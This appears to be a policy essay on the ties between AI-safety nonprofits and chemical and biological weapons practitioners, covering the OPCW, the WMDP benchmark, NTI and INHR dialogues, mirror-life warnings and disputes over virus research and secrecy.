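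The board's secretary encouraged members to suggest speakers, which favoured people the members already knew. The members were largely chemists who use AI, and they mostly invited people who build AI tools for science. Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind did speak about safety and reasoning models, and Teodoro Laino of IBM proposed that developers of powerful chemistry models adopt ethical review and coordinated disclosure, as cybersecurity specialists do. But the speaker list included nobody from SecureBio, METR or any other outside body that tests the companies' models, so the companies could describe their precautions without an independent evaluator to question them.

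Some ideas from AI safety reached the group through its reading. In its final report, the group discusses a proposal, co-written by Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, to test biological AI models for dangerous abilities, and suggests that sellers of chemistry software might do something similar. The report also draws on a catalogue of AI risks whose ten authors include Risto Uuk, who has worked for the Future of Life Institute. The group used Anthropic's Claude to help draft the report.

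Half of the report's 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI, for example to process declarations or train inspectors. The others include approaching companies that sell chemistry software and drawing up a list of warning signs that someone is misusing AI. SecureBio, which studies how models respond to dangerous requests, could probably help with the list. However, the proposed workshops would involve experts "from States Parties", so an American nonprofit might need its government's support to take part.

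OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of slides, describes the group's analysis as "policy-neutral", with political considerations left to the Director-General and governments. Nonprofits with political demands have to make them elsewhere, most obviously at the treaty's annual conference.

### The statement of November 2025

At that conference, held in The Hague from 24 to 28 November 2025, Emad Kiyaei of AiXist and Animesh Roul of the Society for the Study of Peace and Conflict, a think tank in New Delhi, presented a joint statement on AI. They spoke for the CWC Coalition, a network of civil-society groups that support the treaty. AiXist, in full the Consortium on AI and Existential Risks, sounds like an AI-safety group, though most of its delegates in Geneva also appeared on the list of a disarmament organisation.

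In *NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) made six requests. They asked the OPCW to use AI in verification, governments to develop norms for AI in chemical industries, and researchers to share AI tools and findings openly with ethical safeguards. They also asked for transparency about autonomous and military systems. The other two requests were for nonprofits to have a regular place in the OPCW's work on AI and to receive money and training to make use of it.

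Little of this would have surprised the OPCW, which was already working on AI for verification. The statement mentions no benchmark or laboratory trial, so it gave delegates none of the evidence about AI models that AI-safety groups have spent most of their effort collecting. It also calls for open sharing, whereas groups such as SecureBio keep some of their tests private for fear of information hazards.

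The request to join the working group came with only five weeks left in the group's mandate. The group had already held its last full meeting in September, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). The final report recommends stronger relationships with outside organisations, including nongovernmental ones, but its training programme is for member states and none of its recommendations includes funding for nonprofits. It is hard to credit the statement with the recommendation on outside organisations, since nonprofits had attended the Rabat conference a year earlier.

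### The warning from a drug company

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons came from scientists who design medicines. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak at one of its conferences on how new science affects the chemical and biological weapons conventions. While preparing the talk, the company's researchers found that their drug-discovery software could propose highly toxic chemicals as well as medicines.

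They published the finding in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Two of the four authors, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, worked for the company. The others were Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez, who later helped run the Trieste trial of a science board for the BWC. The finding was a computer's prediction and did not show that anyone could make or use the chemicals. Still, the company had no particular interest in arms control and examined its own product because a government laboratory asked it to give a talk.

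In the chemical case, arms-control specialists already had a forum and knew whom to invite, and the researchers could describe their own software without an AI-safety group to interpret it. By contrast, the Virology Capabilities Test began with a question from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, who then had to explain it to virologists, many of whom had never considered it.

The OPCW's board held a two-day workshop on AI in June 2022 that covered drug discovery. The OPCW describes the workshop as following up a 2018 recommendation, although the timing suggests a response to the paper. The paper's influence on AI-safety groups is easier to trace, since Li and colleagues cite it in the first sentence of their WMDP benchmark paper to support the statement that AI is dual-use.

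### Who wrote the chemistry questions

Chemistry is the smallest part of WMDP, the benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised. It has 408 questions, against 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. (The total is now 3,668, down from the 4,157 first announced.)

The author easiest to identify as a working chemist is Mindy Levine of Ariel University in Israel. She leads research on chemical detection, which can reveal spoiled food or workplace hazards (de la Fuente, *Meet the Ariel University professor leading chemical detection research*). By February 2026 she was also president of the American Chemical Society's Israeli chapter (Israel Chemical Society, 2026). Her share of the work is unclear, because Li and colleagues say only that academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and do not credit individuals by subject. The acknowledgements list 24 other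 people without giving their fields. Some are recognisable as biosecurity specialists, such as Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and a few may be chemists.

Researchers have also made less use of the chemistry questions. Li and colleagues tried unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model, only for biology and cybersecurity, because they were less sure that the benefit in chemistry would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. That worry is sensible, since a model that forgot much of its chemistry would be less useful to students and pharmacists. Later researchers have often focused on the same two subjects. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, describes all three parts of the benchmark but reports results only for biology and cybersecurity.

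SecureBio's later tests cover biology, and its published work gives no sign that it has recruited chemists as it did virologists. A private chemistry test may exist, since SecureBio keeps one of its virology tests private. AI companies also assess chemical risks themselves. But public sources show dozens of virologists who have worked on the nonprofits' tests and few identifiable chemists.

### Why chemistry gets less attention

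The main reason is probably the scale of the possible harm, since a virus can spread from person to person while a toxic chemical injures only the people it reaches. AI-safety groups and their donors care most about catastrophes that could spread worldwide. Even within biology, Li and colleagues concentrated on agents that pass between people, where they thought most of the new risk lay. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to both AI safety and biosecurity, calls its programme "Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness", which does not mention chemistry.

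Chemical weapons specialists could fairly object that their problem is a present one. At its 2025 session the OPCW's board discussed AI, but it also advised on missions to help Syria meet its treaty obligations (OPCW, 2025). Specialists who still have weapons to find and destroy have less reason to reorganise their field around what chatbots might do. Lentzos complained that donors were drawing biosecurity experts towards unlikely worldwide disasters, and that complaint would apply with even more force here if the donors became interested in chemical weapons.

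The strength of the OPCW is a good explanation for the nonprofits' absence from The Hague. It can get advice from its own board, from universities and directly from AI companies, so it has little need of an intermediary. But the OPCW's strength does not explain why the nonprofits have recruited so few chemists to write tests, which donors' priorities explain better. No treaty body prevents the nonprofits from paying chemists for questions, and the BWC's weakness is not what brought virologists to SecureBio.

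Under its terms of reference, the working group sought people with expertise in AI, "especially in the context of the chemical sciences", or in implementing the treaty. An AI-safety group without chemists would struggle to qualify, and a group that rarely meets the OPCW's experts will find it harder to recruit chemists. Hiring one or two well-respected chemists might help such a group more than another statement to the annual conference.

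### Who sets the agenda

The Director-General set the working group's questions, which covered AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The WMDP consortium set the aims of its benchmark, but the specialists helped work out how an attacker might use AI. This gave them more influence than the virologists who answered a later call for questions. Kiyaei and Roul chose their own subject, but governments had no obligation to respond.

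Levine is a named author of WMDP, a stronger role than most of the virologists who wrote for the VCT had. The group in The Hague consisted mainly of practitioners, who designed the inquiry within its terms of reference and wrote the report. No AI-safety nonprofit had an equivalent role there.

WMDP's experts could remove a sensitive question by flagging it. The OPCW's working group aimed for consensus on everything it published, so each member had considerable power to get a passage changed. The group's 14 invited speakers and the nonprofits at the conference had no such power.

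Levine's co-authorship of a 2024 paper is the clearest tie between the Center for AI Safety and a working chemist, but no public record shows that they have worked together since. The OPCW's arrangements are more durable because its board will continue even if interest in AI fades, and the working group wants the OPCW to keep monitoring AI through its staff, expert meetings or smaller groups of board members. Expert meetings are the most likely way for an AI-safety nonprofit to get involved, but it would need an invitation.

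## Conferences, dialogues and joint statements

Any organisation can call a meeting outside the treaty bodies. Since 2024 AI-safety nonprofits have paid for some meetings on AI and biology, attended others and signed the resulting texts, but the established network convenes most of these meetings. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and meetings of unofficial experts Track 2. Track 2 experts cannot commit a state to anything, so they can keep meeting when their governments are barely talking, but governments can easily ignore what they agree.

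### The Washington roundtable

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held their roundtable at a Washington hotel on 12 June 2025. The institute paid for the event and provided one of the three background papers that participants read beforehand. Its author, Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, emphasized how little the tests had shown so far. He described a RAND exercise in which language models did not significantly improve plans for imaginary attacks, compared with the internet alone, and an OpenAI study that found at most a mild gain from GPT-4. He expected stronger models to change this. He also warned policymakers against both complacency and hyperbole, much as Lentzos, Muti and their colleagues had in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* nine months earlier.

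The participants disagreed about where the danger lay. Some worried that chatbots would give many more people useful knowledge, and others that specialised design tools would let experts do more harm. Others pointed out that laboratory work is still hard. They came closest to agreeing that the evidence was poor. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Federation's first policy option was therefore a fast government programme to measure uplift, with enough biologists to close the gap in expertise between the two communities.

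The Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the conclusion of the 18-month project, with a report and awards at the *AI & Global Risk Gala* in Washington's International Spy Museum on 20 May. The report, *Converging Risks*, draws on meetings about AI and biosecurity, cybersecurity, nuclear weapons and military systems. The announced guests included four members of Congress. The partnership gave the Future of Life Institute an experienced Washington host and an audience of legislators.

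### NTI's forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) started its forum on AI and biology with an online meeting on 10 and 11 April 2024. NTI counted more than 25 participants, including people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India and Nigeria. The forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum, has two technical groups, one on biological design tools and one on assessing risks and evaluating models. A member quoted in NTI's *Risky Business* (2024) thought one group's strength was its knowledge of fields adjacent to AI, such as DNA screening and laboratory automation. AI specialists are a minority in the forum. Of the 19 members who agreed to be listed on NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, only Brian Tse of Concordia AI clearly comes from an AI-safety group.

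In July 2025 the forum issued NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). Its signatories thought AI was likely to lower the barriers for attackers and might also help a skilled attacker design something worse than nature has produced. They thought the second danger could arise within a few years without adequate safeguards.

The list on NTI's site has 43 names. Four come from AI-safety bodies:

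- Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety
- Brian Tse of Concordia AI
- Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk
- Yoshua Bengio, whose affiliations include LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build safer AI

Including policy groups concerned with extreme risks in general adds a fifth person, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Most of the others work in biology, public health or biosecurity, including the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA.

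Hendrycks's signature connects the established network to an organisation that registered for none of the three treaty meetings counted earlier. But signing required very little. According to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, affiliations were given for identification only, and readers could email to join the list, which had "more than 35" names at launch. The announcement's specific requests, such as public money for safeguards on biological AI tools, were NTI's own, so signing the statement did not mean endorsing them.

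The forum's most substantial result for the two communities came in 2026, when NTI and Concordia AI set up a working group on how to test AI models for biological abilities, with technical input from SecureBio. Its members come from organisations that build or run such tests in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. NTI says the group will compare published methods and agree on the minimum that every evaluator should report. Such a standard is needed because a model can score differently on the same test when one evaluator sets its reasoning effort to "high" and another to "max", and evaluators don't always report the setting. Ho and Berg had complained of similar gaps in what AI companies disclose.

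This working group is a much closer tie than the statement, since Concordia AI helps run it and its members plan to write a research agenda, a classification of tests and a reporting template together. They also plan an exercise in which everyone applies the same finding to a decision about releasing a model, to see whether disagreements come from the evidence, assumptions about the attacker or each organisation's thresholds. That exercise would suit the Virology Capabilities Test, from which SecureBio and Hendrycks drew very different conclusions. The group's starting position is closer to SecureBio's. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) states that none of the tests or trials it covers measures biological risk directly.

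The group's members may discuss only lawfully public information, and they may not exchange private questions, data or system settings. They can work out why two published scores differ, but they can't check either one. These rules probably make it possible for Chinese and American evaluators to sit in the same group. NTI does not publish the membership, so outsiders can't tell how many members have worked in a laboratory.

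### Two dialogues with Chinese experts

INHR, the nonprofit that brought such a mixed delegation to Geneva, runs a dialogue with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The dialogue is mainly about the safety of military AI and includes retired generals, diplomats and company staff from 13 countries, including Russia. In May 2024 it formed a working group on AI and biotechnology, which met in Thailand, in the United States and online. That month, DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand. The meeting was probably part of the same dialogue and took place about a week after the two governments opened official talks on AI in Geneva. In 2025 the working group met alongside the AI for Good summit and the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva and the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

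The result was INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), a list of 20 proposals. Some come from the AI-safety agenda, such as testing models before release and considering limits on the release of model weights. Others would appeal to arms-control specialists, such as screening DNA orders and giving the Biological Weapons Convention a source of scientific advice. The seventh, which reflects laboratory experience, advises people who test AI models for dangerous abilities not to confirm a result in the lab if doing so would create the hazard they fear.

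Concordia AI was the only AI-safety group among the fourteen organisations that endorsed the text. CNAS staff helped write it, but CNAS does not endorse statements as an institution. For the launch in Geneva on 12 December 2025, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025) lists a biosafety specialist from Tianjin University, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a retired Indian general and a moderator from INHR. None of the four came from an AI-safety nonprofit.

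Another version of INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, undated but probably later, has 15 endorsers. It adds AI Safety Asia and Pour Demain, a think tank in Belgium and Switzerland that works on AI policy, and omits St Petersburg State University without explanation. The 20 recommendations are the same in both versions, so if this one is later, the two new endorsers signed a text that was already finished.

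Through the dialogue, American and Chinese organisations also endorsed a text that describes the Tianjin guidelines for scientists as a useful precedent. Eight months later, the US delegation in Geneva tried to delete a reference to those guidelines from the treaty draft, so the experts' agreement had apparently not persuaded the American government.

NTI's dialogue with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) is narrower and has no visible AI-safety participant. The two bodies first brought American and Chinese experts together in 2024. They met online in January 2025 and discussed oversight of dual-use research, DNA screening, safeguards for AI in biology and the training of younger specialists (NTI, 2025). They met again in Beijing that November. In February 2026 they published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology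 Innovation*, which contains seven requests to the international community. Only the co-chairs, Dai Huaicheng for CACDA and Jaime Yassif for NTI, signed it.

The joint statement goes further than most on DNA by calling for mandatory screening of both orders and customers. It addresses "non-state actors", meaning terrorists and other private groups, and leaves out state programmes, which Lentzos considers the greater danger. Neither government would object to that focus, which may be why the co-chairs could agree. AI-safety nonprofits similarly overlook state programmes, since their trials and tests mostly concern novices.

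### Counting the names

| Meeting | Convener | Published result | AI-safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington roundtable, June 2025 | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | Report, January 2026 | Co-convener and funder; author of one of three background papers |
| AIxBio Global Forum, since April 2024 | NTI | Statement, July 2025 | 4 of 43 signatories |
| Working group on AI and biotechnology, since May 2024 | INHR and CNAS | Recommendations, December 2025 | 1 of 14 endorsers, then 3 of 15 |
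| US-Chinese biosecurity dialogue, since 2024 | NTI and CACDA | Joint statement, February 2026 | 0 of 2 signatories |

AI-safety groups are a small minority wherever the established biosecurity network chooses the participants. This is unsurprising at meetings about biology, and a biosecurity forum would be worse if computer scientists outnumbered biologists.

The lists also overlap. Five of INHR's 14 endorsers employ someone who signed NTI's statement: Concordia AI, Johns Hopkins, the Tianjin centre, the biosecurity donor Sentinel Bio, and IBBIS, which Piers Millett runs. An official who received both texts in 2025 was therefore not getting two independent verdicts. Concordia AI is the only AI-safety group that has become a regular participant. Tse was a member of the forum, signed its statement and spoke for it at a side event in Geneva, and Concordia endorsed INHR's text. Its offices in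 Beijing and Singapore help to explain this, since conveners want a Chinese participant who knows AI and there are few.

### Where practitioners go anyway

Dialogues on AI and biology attract people already interested in the subject. Taking part in the meetings that practitioners attend for their own work would be a harder test of a nonprofit's ties to them. These meetings include the American Society for Microbiology's biothreats meeting, the annual conference of the biosafety association ABSA and the Global Health Security Conference. Practitioners largely choose the speakers there, and the audience may have biosafety officers who have never thought about chatbots.

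The evidence from such meetings is limited, and it is unclear whether AI-safety nonprofits have spoken at the biothreats or ABSA meetings in 2025 and 2026. SecureBio went to the American Society for Virology's meeting to recruit question writers. NTI took part in several sessions of the 2026 Global Health Security Conference in Kuala Lumpur and advertised two of them, one about an index of African health systems and the other about partnerships at a time of shrinking budgets. NTI discusses AI with diplomats in Geneva, but it evidently expected health officials to care more about funding.

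The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the biodefence programme at George Mason University, advertised 12 events and courses in its issue of 17 July. They covered vaccines, laboratory accidents, disarmament law and the spread of disease between animals and people. Only one, a two-day workshop by the US National Academy of Medicine, had AI in its title, and no AI-safety nonprofit organised any of them. The only direct appeal from the AI world came from a company, OpenAI, which was offering $50,000 to anyone who could reliably defeat its biological safeguards. One midsummer issue is a small sample of what the field is offered.

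The established network is also building its own capacity. An earlier issue in July reported that Aparupa Sengupta, who had recently worked at NTI, had founded Global BioFutures to work on the governance of AI and biotechnology, especially in poorer countries. Gregory Koblentz, who directs the George Mason programme, joined its advisory board. In March 2026 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, held a workshop on converging technologies, which Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Biosecurity 2026* as drawing on policy, military, academic and technical communities.

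Biosecurity organizations also attend AI events. RAND and NTI held a workshop alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, the workshop's title billed it as a discussion between biosecurity experts and AI developers about the work of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Established groups can evidently reach both companies and governments at an AI summit without an AI-safety nonprofit to introduce them. An AI-safety group wanting a similar place at a biosafety conference would probably need a practitioner to propose the session.

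### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*. Nobody has made such an organism, and the group thought doing so would take at least a decade. They feared the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasoning so that other specialists could criticise it.

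"Confronting risks of mirror life" had signatories who might themselves have built a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one and stopped after studying the risks. The Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter also signed, as did people better known for biosecurity, such as Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins and Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio. They asked funders not to support any project meant to create mirror bacteria. The donor-backed Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has since arranged further discussions, which has kept donors working with scientists who can judge the risks.

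Concern about mirror life spread quickly. It was not among the themes that NTI listed for its online dialogue with Chinese experts a month after the warning, but the February 2026 joint statement included a "shared view that such organisms should never be created". By August two governments were backing a briefing on mirror life in Geneva. No statement on AI and biology has been as definite, and the joint statement's only request on AI is for "technical guardrails".

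Much of the difference comes from the problems themselves. Few laboratories could attempt a mirror bacterium, nobody sells one, and most biologists would lose nothing under a ban. AI models already have more than a billion users and earn their makers a great deal of money. Only one of the 43 signatories of NTI's statement, Anjali Gopal of Anthropic, was listed under a leading AI developer. It would be unfair to blame AI-safety groups for failing to get a comparable promise.

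They could copy the order of work on mirror life, though. The mirror-life scientists wrote the technical case together before asking anyone else to agree with it, and those with the most to lose helped write it. At least five of them (Inglesby, Esvelt, George Church, David Relman and Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin) also signed NTI's statement on AI. These scientists were willing to sign a warning about AI, and the new evaluation group could ask them for more than a signature.

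### What participants could refuse

Conveners chose the subject of each dialogue. The Future of Life Institute helped choose the roundtable's subject because it was a partner and funder, and Concordia AI helps choose the evaluation group's subject because it does part of the work. Other AI-safety groups accepted subjects that NTI or INHR had set. Some of the people who framed the question about mirror life were asking whether to abandon their own research.

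A signatory can refuse a text only as a whole, as CNAS does by policy. Participants in the Washington roundtable had less power, because the Federation drew up the policy options after the meeting. Members of the evaluation group will review drafts, which gives them a real chance to change the result. The group's membership is unpublished, though, so outsiders won't learn who used that chance. Adamala had the strongest position because she could both sign the conclusion and stop the work it was about.

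The roundtable's project ended on schedule. NTI's forum is in its third year, and NTI says the dialogue with CACDA will continue, although Yassif has left. The AI-safety side's place in these meetings is less secure because it rests to a surprising degree on Concordia AI, whose value to the conveners depends partly on Beijing and Washington continuing to tolerate such contacts.

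## Disputes over virus research, secrecy and the threat from novices

Kevin Esvelt, the founder of SecureBio, signed the public warnings about mirror life and about AI alongside working biologists. He has also told the US Congress that some virus research could give terrorists weapons. SecureBio needs virologists to write its tests, so his dispute with some of them matters to AI-safety groups too. Practitioners also disagree with many people in those groups about secrecy and how much of a threat novices pose.

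### The search for pandemic viruses

In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) announced DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million project to be led by Washington State University. According to the Lewiston Tribune (2023), staff would collect more than 800,000 samples, mostly from wildlife, and catalogue viruses that might one day spread to people.

Two months later Esvelt testified to a House subcommittee against this kind of work. In *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021), he argued that "any virus capable of causing another pandemic is a weapon of mass destruction". Nobody had such a weapon, he thought, because nobody knew which animal viruses would spread well between people. Perhaps a few hundred of the millions of viruses in nature could. He compared the laboratory experiments that identify them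 to nuclear tests, because both convince the world that a weapon would work.

Esvelt estimated that once scientists had identified such a virus, more than 5,000 people with doctorates would have the skill to make it, and perhaps as many technicians and students. For the first figure, he started with the two million doctorates that universities had awarded in relevant subjects over 30 years. He assumed that one holder in 20 had the right laboratory training and that one in 20 of those was skilled enough. Both fractions are guesses. If only one in 100 of the trained people were skilled enough, the total would be 1,000, which he would still consider far too many.

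Esvelt also thought the benefits were small. Moderna had designed its COVID-19 vaccine in less than two days, so knowing a virus in advance would save little development time. Scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for pandemic viruses without finding a truly credible threat. He wanted the government to move the money to early-warning systems, often within the same programmes. He said the experiments he objected to made up well under 1% of virology.

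Supporters of the search believe that finding a virus before the first human case would speed up vaccines and help people avoid the animals that carry it. Esvelt's reply on vaccines is strong, but he conceded that experts hotly dispute whether prediction helps prevention. The failure to find a credible threat also weakens both sides' arguments. If searches rarely turn up a dangerous virus, they are poor value for money but also less dangerous than Esvelt feared.

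Researchers who study emerging diseases in the field can point to practical results. A network funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported faster and more accurate detection of several pathogens in West Africa, including a variety of dengue. In Scientific American, Weaver, one of the researchers, cited the Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016 as an example of how an obscure virus can reach thousands of Americans. These are good arguments for surveillance, which Esvelt also supports, but weaker ones for cataloguing viruses that have never infected anyone.

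In January 2023 Goodrum and colleagues defended their field in *Virology under the Microscope*, published in three journals of the American Society for Microbiology. They pointed to more than 60 years of work on vaccines and antiviral drugs, and complained that a "small but vocal group" had confused legitimate questions about laboratory safety with the uncertainty over where COVID-19 came from. Bahry replied in one of the three journals with *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* (2023), which counted 156 virologists behind the commentary, including editors-in-chief of the society's journals.

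The commentary and the testimony deal with different dangers. Goodrum and colleagues were mainly concerned with accusations about accidents and the origin of the pandemic. Esvelt asked Congress to assume that there would be no accidents. He argued that the research would still be a mistake because someone could misuse the results, so showing that a laboratory is safe would not answer his objection.

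### What became of the programme and the rules

USAID dropped DEEP VZN in 2023. BMJ Group credits the journalist David Willman with revealing the decision, which followed private criticism from both parties and from officials in the Biden White House who feared the project could start a pandemic. The project had received about 10% of its promised money and had no permission to begin field work, according to Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*. Senator Risch said he had held up the funding because USAID lacked the controls to keep any viruses it found from causing an outbreak (*Risch on termination of virus hunting program*). Tom Kawula, who directs the global health school at Washington State University, told the Lewiston Tribune the project could have done a lot of good but got tangled up in politics.

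Esvelt got the outcome he wanted, but these accounts do not show that his testimony caused it. The officials and the senator mostly feared an accident, and they had the power to stop the funding.

Federal rules on gain-of-function research have also become stricter. This research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, usually to learn how it might evolve or how to stop it. In May 2024 the Biden administration widened the range of experiments that needed special review (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). A year later President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for the riskiest of this work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts thought its wording too broad.

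The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in full on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society and that would, for example, make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Scientists who realise during a project that their work may fall under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours, and those who don't can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the earlier suspension stays in force until they do.

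The microbiology society, now called ASM, objected that the prohibited categories were so broad that the policy would hinder the response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safe facilities and training instead, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service on infectious disease. Lipsitch was also uneasy because he thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ).

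In October 2026 NIH revived its network for studying emerging diseases but barred it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). The ban is closer to what Esvelt asked for than the July policy, which mainly covers work that makes pathogens more dangerous. He was at least as worried about experiments that would show that a natural virus could cause a pandemic.

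The July policy also leaves out much of what worries AI-safety groups. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. Otherwise, the rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent. The White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor AI and biology, but for now a virologist may reasonably wonder why the government restricts laboratory work so much more than computational work.

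### Whether the quarrel drove virologists away

Despite the dispute, SecureBio recruited several dozen virologists for the Virology Capabilities Test after Esvelt's testimony, and probably after the 2023 commentary too. The staff virologist who described the recruitment did not mention hostility.

But most of the recruits were fairly junior, and many may not have known who founded SecureBio. Senior scientists who run field programmes had more to lose from Esvelt's proposals. SecureBio has not published how many virologists turned it down or why, so some eminent scientists may have quietly refused, though this is unproven.

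80,000 Hours interviewed biosecurity experts and published 14 anonymous answers about misconceptions in the field, in an instalment by Franz and Alexanian. One interviewee had heard people complain that pathogen researchers would not engage with them, although the same people spoke extremely negatively both about those researchers and to them. In the interviewee's experience, researchers approached as collaborators were very enthusiastic and willing to change their practices, and when they refused, they saw a real harm from caution that the biosecurity side had not recognised or given enough weight.

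Esvelt testified that he deeply respected the people who ran the virus programmes. He also said that most scientists are seldom encouraged to think about misuse, and that even those who think about it are unlikely to grasp the security implications on their own. He may be right, but a virologist who has spent twenty years working on dangerous pathogens could easily take offence.

Another of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees also thought that discovering new pandemic viruses was probably bad, but faulted the effective altruism movement's biosecurity specialists for reaching that conclusion without ever seriously weighing the benefits.

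### Who decides what is too dangerous to say

The best argument for withholding information that could help an attacker is that nobody can take it back once it is published. This is a good reason for SecureBio to keep the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test private, and for RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience not to name the AI biological tools they rated most dangerous.

The practitioners' main objection is that nobody can check a claim without seeing the reasons for it. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees called it "crazy" to let concern about information hazards decide everything, because defenders would give up the chance to understand a threat just to avoid telling someone slightly more than the huge public literature already does. The interviewee preferred a race between attackers and defenders to what they saw as unilateral disarmament.

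Members of the effective altruism movement have argued about the same problem on their own forum. The scholar who complained there about gatekeepers gave the example of protective equipment, which the movement's biosecurity specialists often recommend. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion at $500 each and would last only around five years. To justify that spending, advocates would have to explain which threats ordinary masks could not handle, the kind of detail they avoid discussing. The scholar's mentor thought this reticence made outsiders suspicious and was already causing a backlash.

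A critic who believes the movement overestimates biological risk described a more extreme case, in which senior members would not say what the danger was because the details were too hazardous. The critic suggested they take their concerns to a government health agency or the CIA for an independent opinion, but they declined. One of them accepted that the critic had no reason to believe a claim they would not argue in detail.

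Tessa Alexanian, who helped write the movement's advice on information hazards, replied that publishing a description of a threat detailed enough to satisfy such a sceptic would probably do more harm than good. She also thought the dispute was often about whether a pandemic could end civilisation, which matters a great deal inside the movement and very little outside it. This is a fair point about most policy, since a health minister who knows an epidemic could kill millions does not need a secret scenario in which it kills everyone. But her point does not help a sceptic decide how likely even the smaller epidemic is.

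The forum's participants had different ideas about who should decide. Alexanian's guidance relies largely on individual judgement and private conversations, and she acknowledged that some people would prefer explicit rules. The scholar proposed a fuller manual, a trusted person newcomers could text with questions, and a closed online forum. All these measures would leave the decision with people in the movement, so they would help its newcomers more than they would help a sceptical virologist.

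Practitioners also keep secrets. One of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees said that much of the record on biological weapons was classified and that many published accounts were wrong as a result. But when a nonprofit withholds a threat assessment, there may be no one outside the original team who is entitled to see it, as there usually is in a government.

A better arrangement is for outsiders to examine the material in confidence and publish a signed judgement. Participants in the Washington roundtable suggested something similar, with public findings for accountability and protected channels for sensitive details, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Under the July 2026 policy, the review body is asked to report on its recommendations every year, leaving out hazardous information. Active Site came close to this model when it gave a board of named advisers a say over publication.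 SecureBio could similarly name the panel that chose the pathogens for the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test without revealing any questions, although some members may have asked for anonymity.

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria published their technical reasoning, which helped other specialists judge it. Publishing was easier to justify because they thought the danger was at least a decade away. A group that believes a danger is only months away has a better case for keeping its reasoning secret.

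### Novices and the history of weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel have studied why past biological weapons programmes succeeded or failed. They argue that the main barriers are organisation and tacit knowledge, which people and teams pass on by working together and can lose when a team breaks up. A programme with money, documents and trained staff can still fail if its managers keep groups apart for secrecy, or if everyone who knows how to make the process work leaves. On this account, an AI model that makes written information easier to find removes one of the smaller obstacles.

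Two of Franz and Alexanian's interviewees made versions of the argument. One estimated that someone could learn the steps in ten hours with Google and perhaps one hour with ChatGPT, but that the rest of the process would take months or years and give investigators plenty of signals to notice. The other said that states had struggled to develop these weapons, that terrorists had been very unsuccessful with them, and that most countries and terrorist groups did not want them. Lentzos makes a similar point about motive in her criticism of donors.

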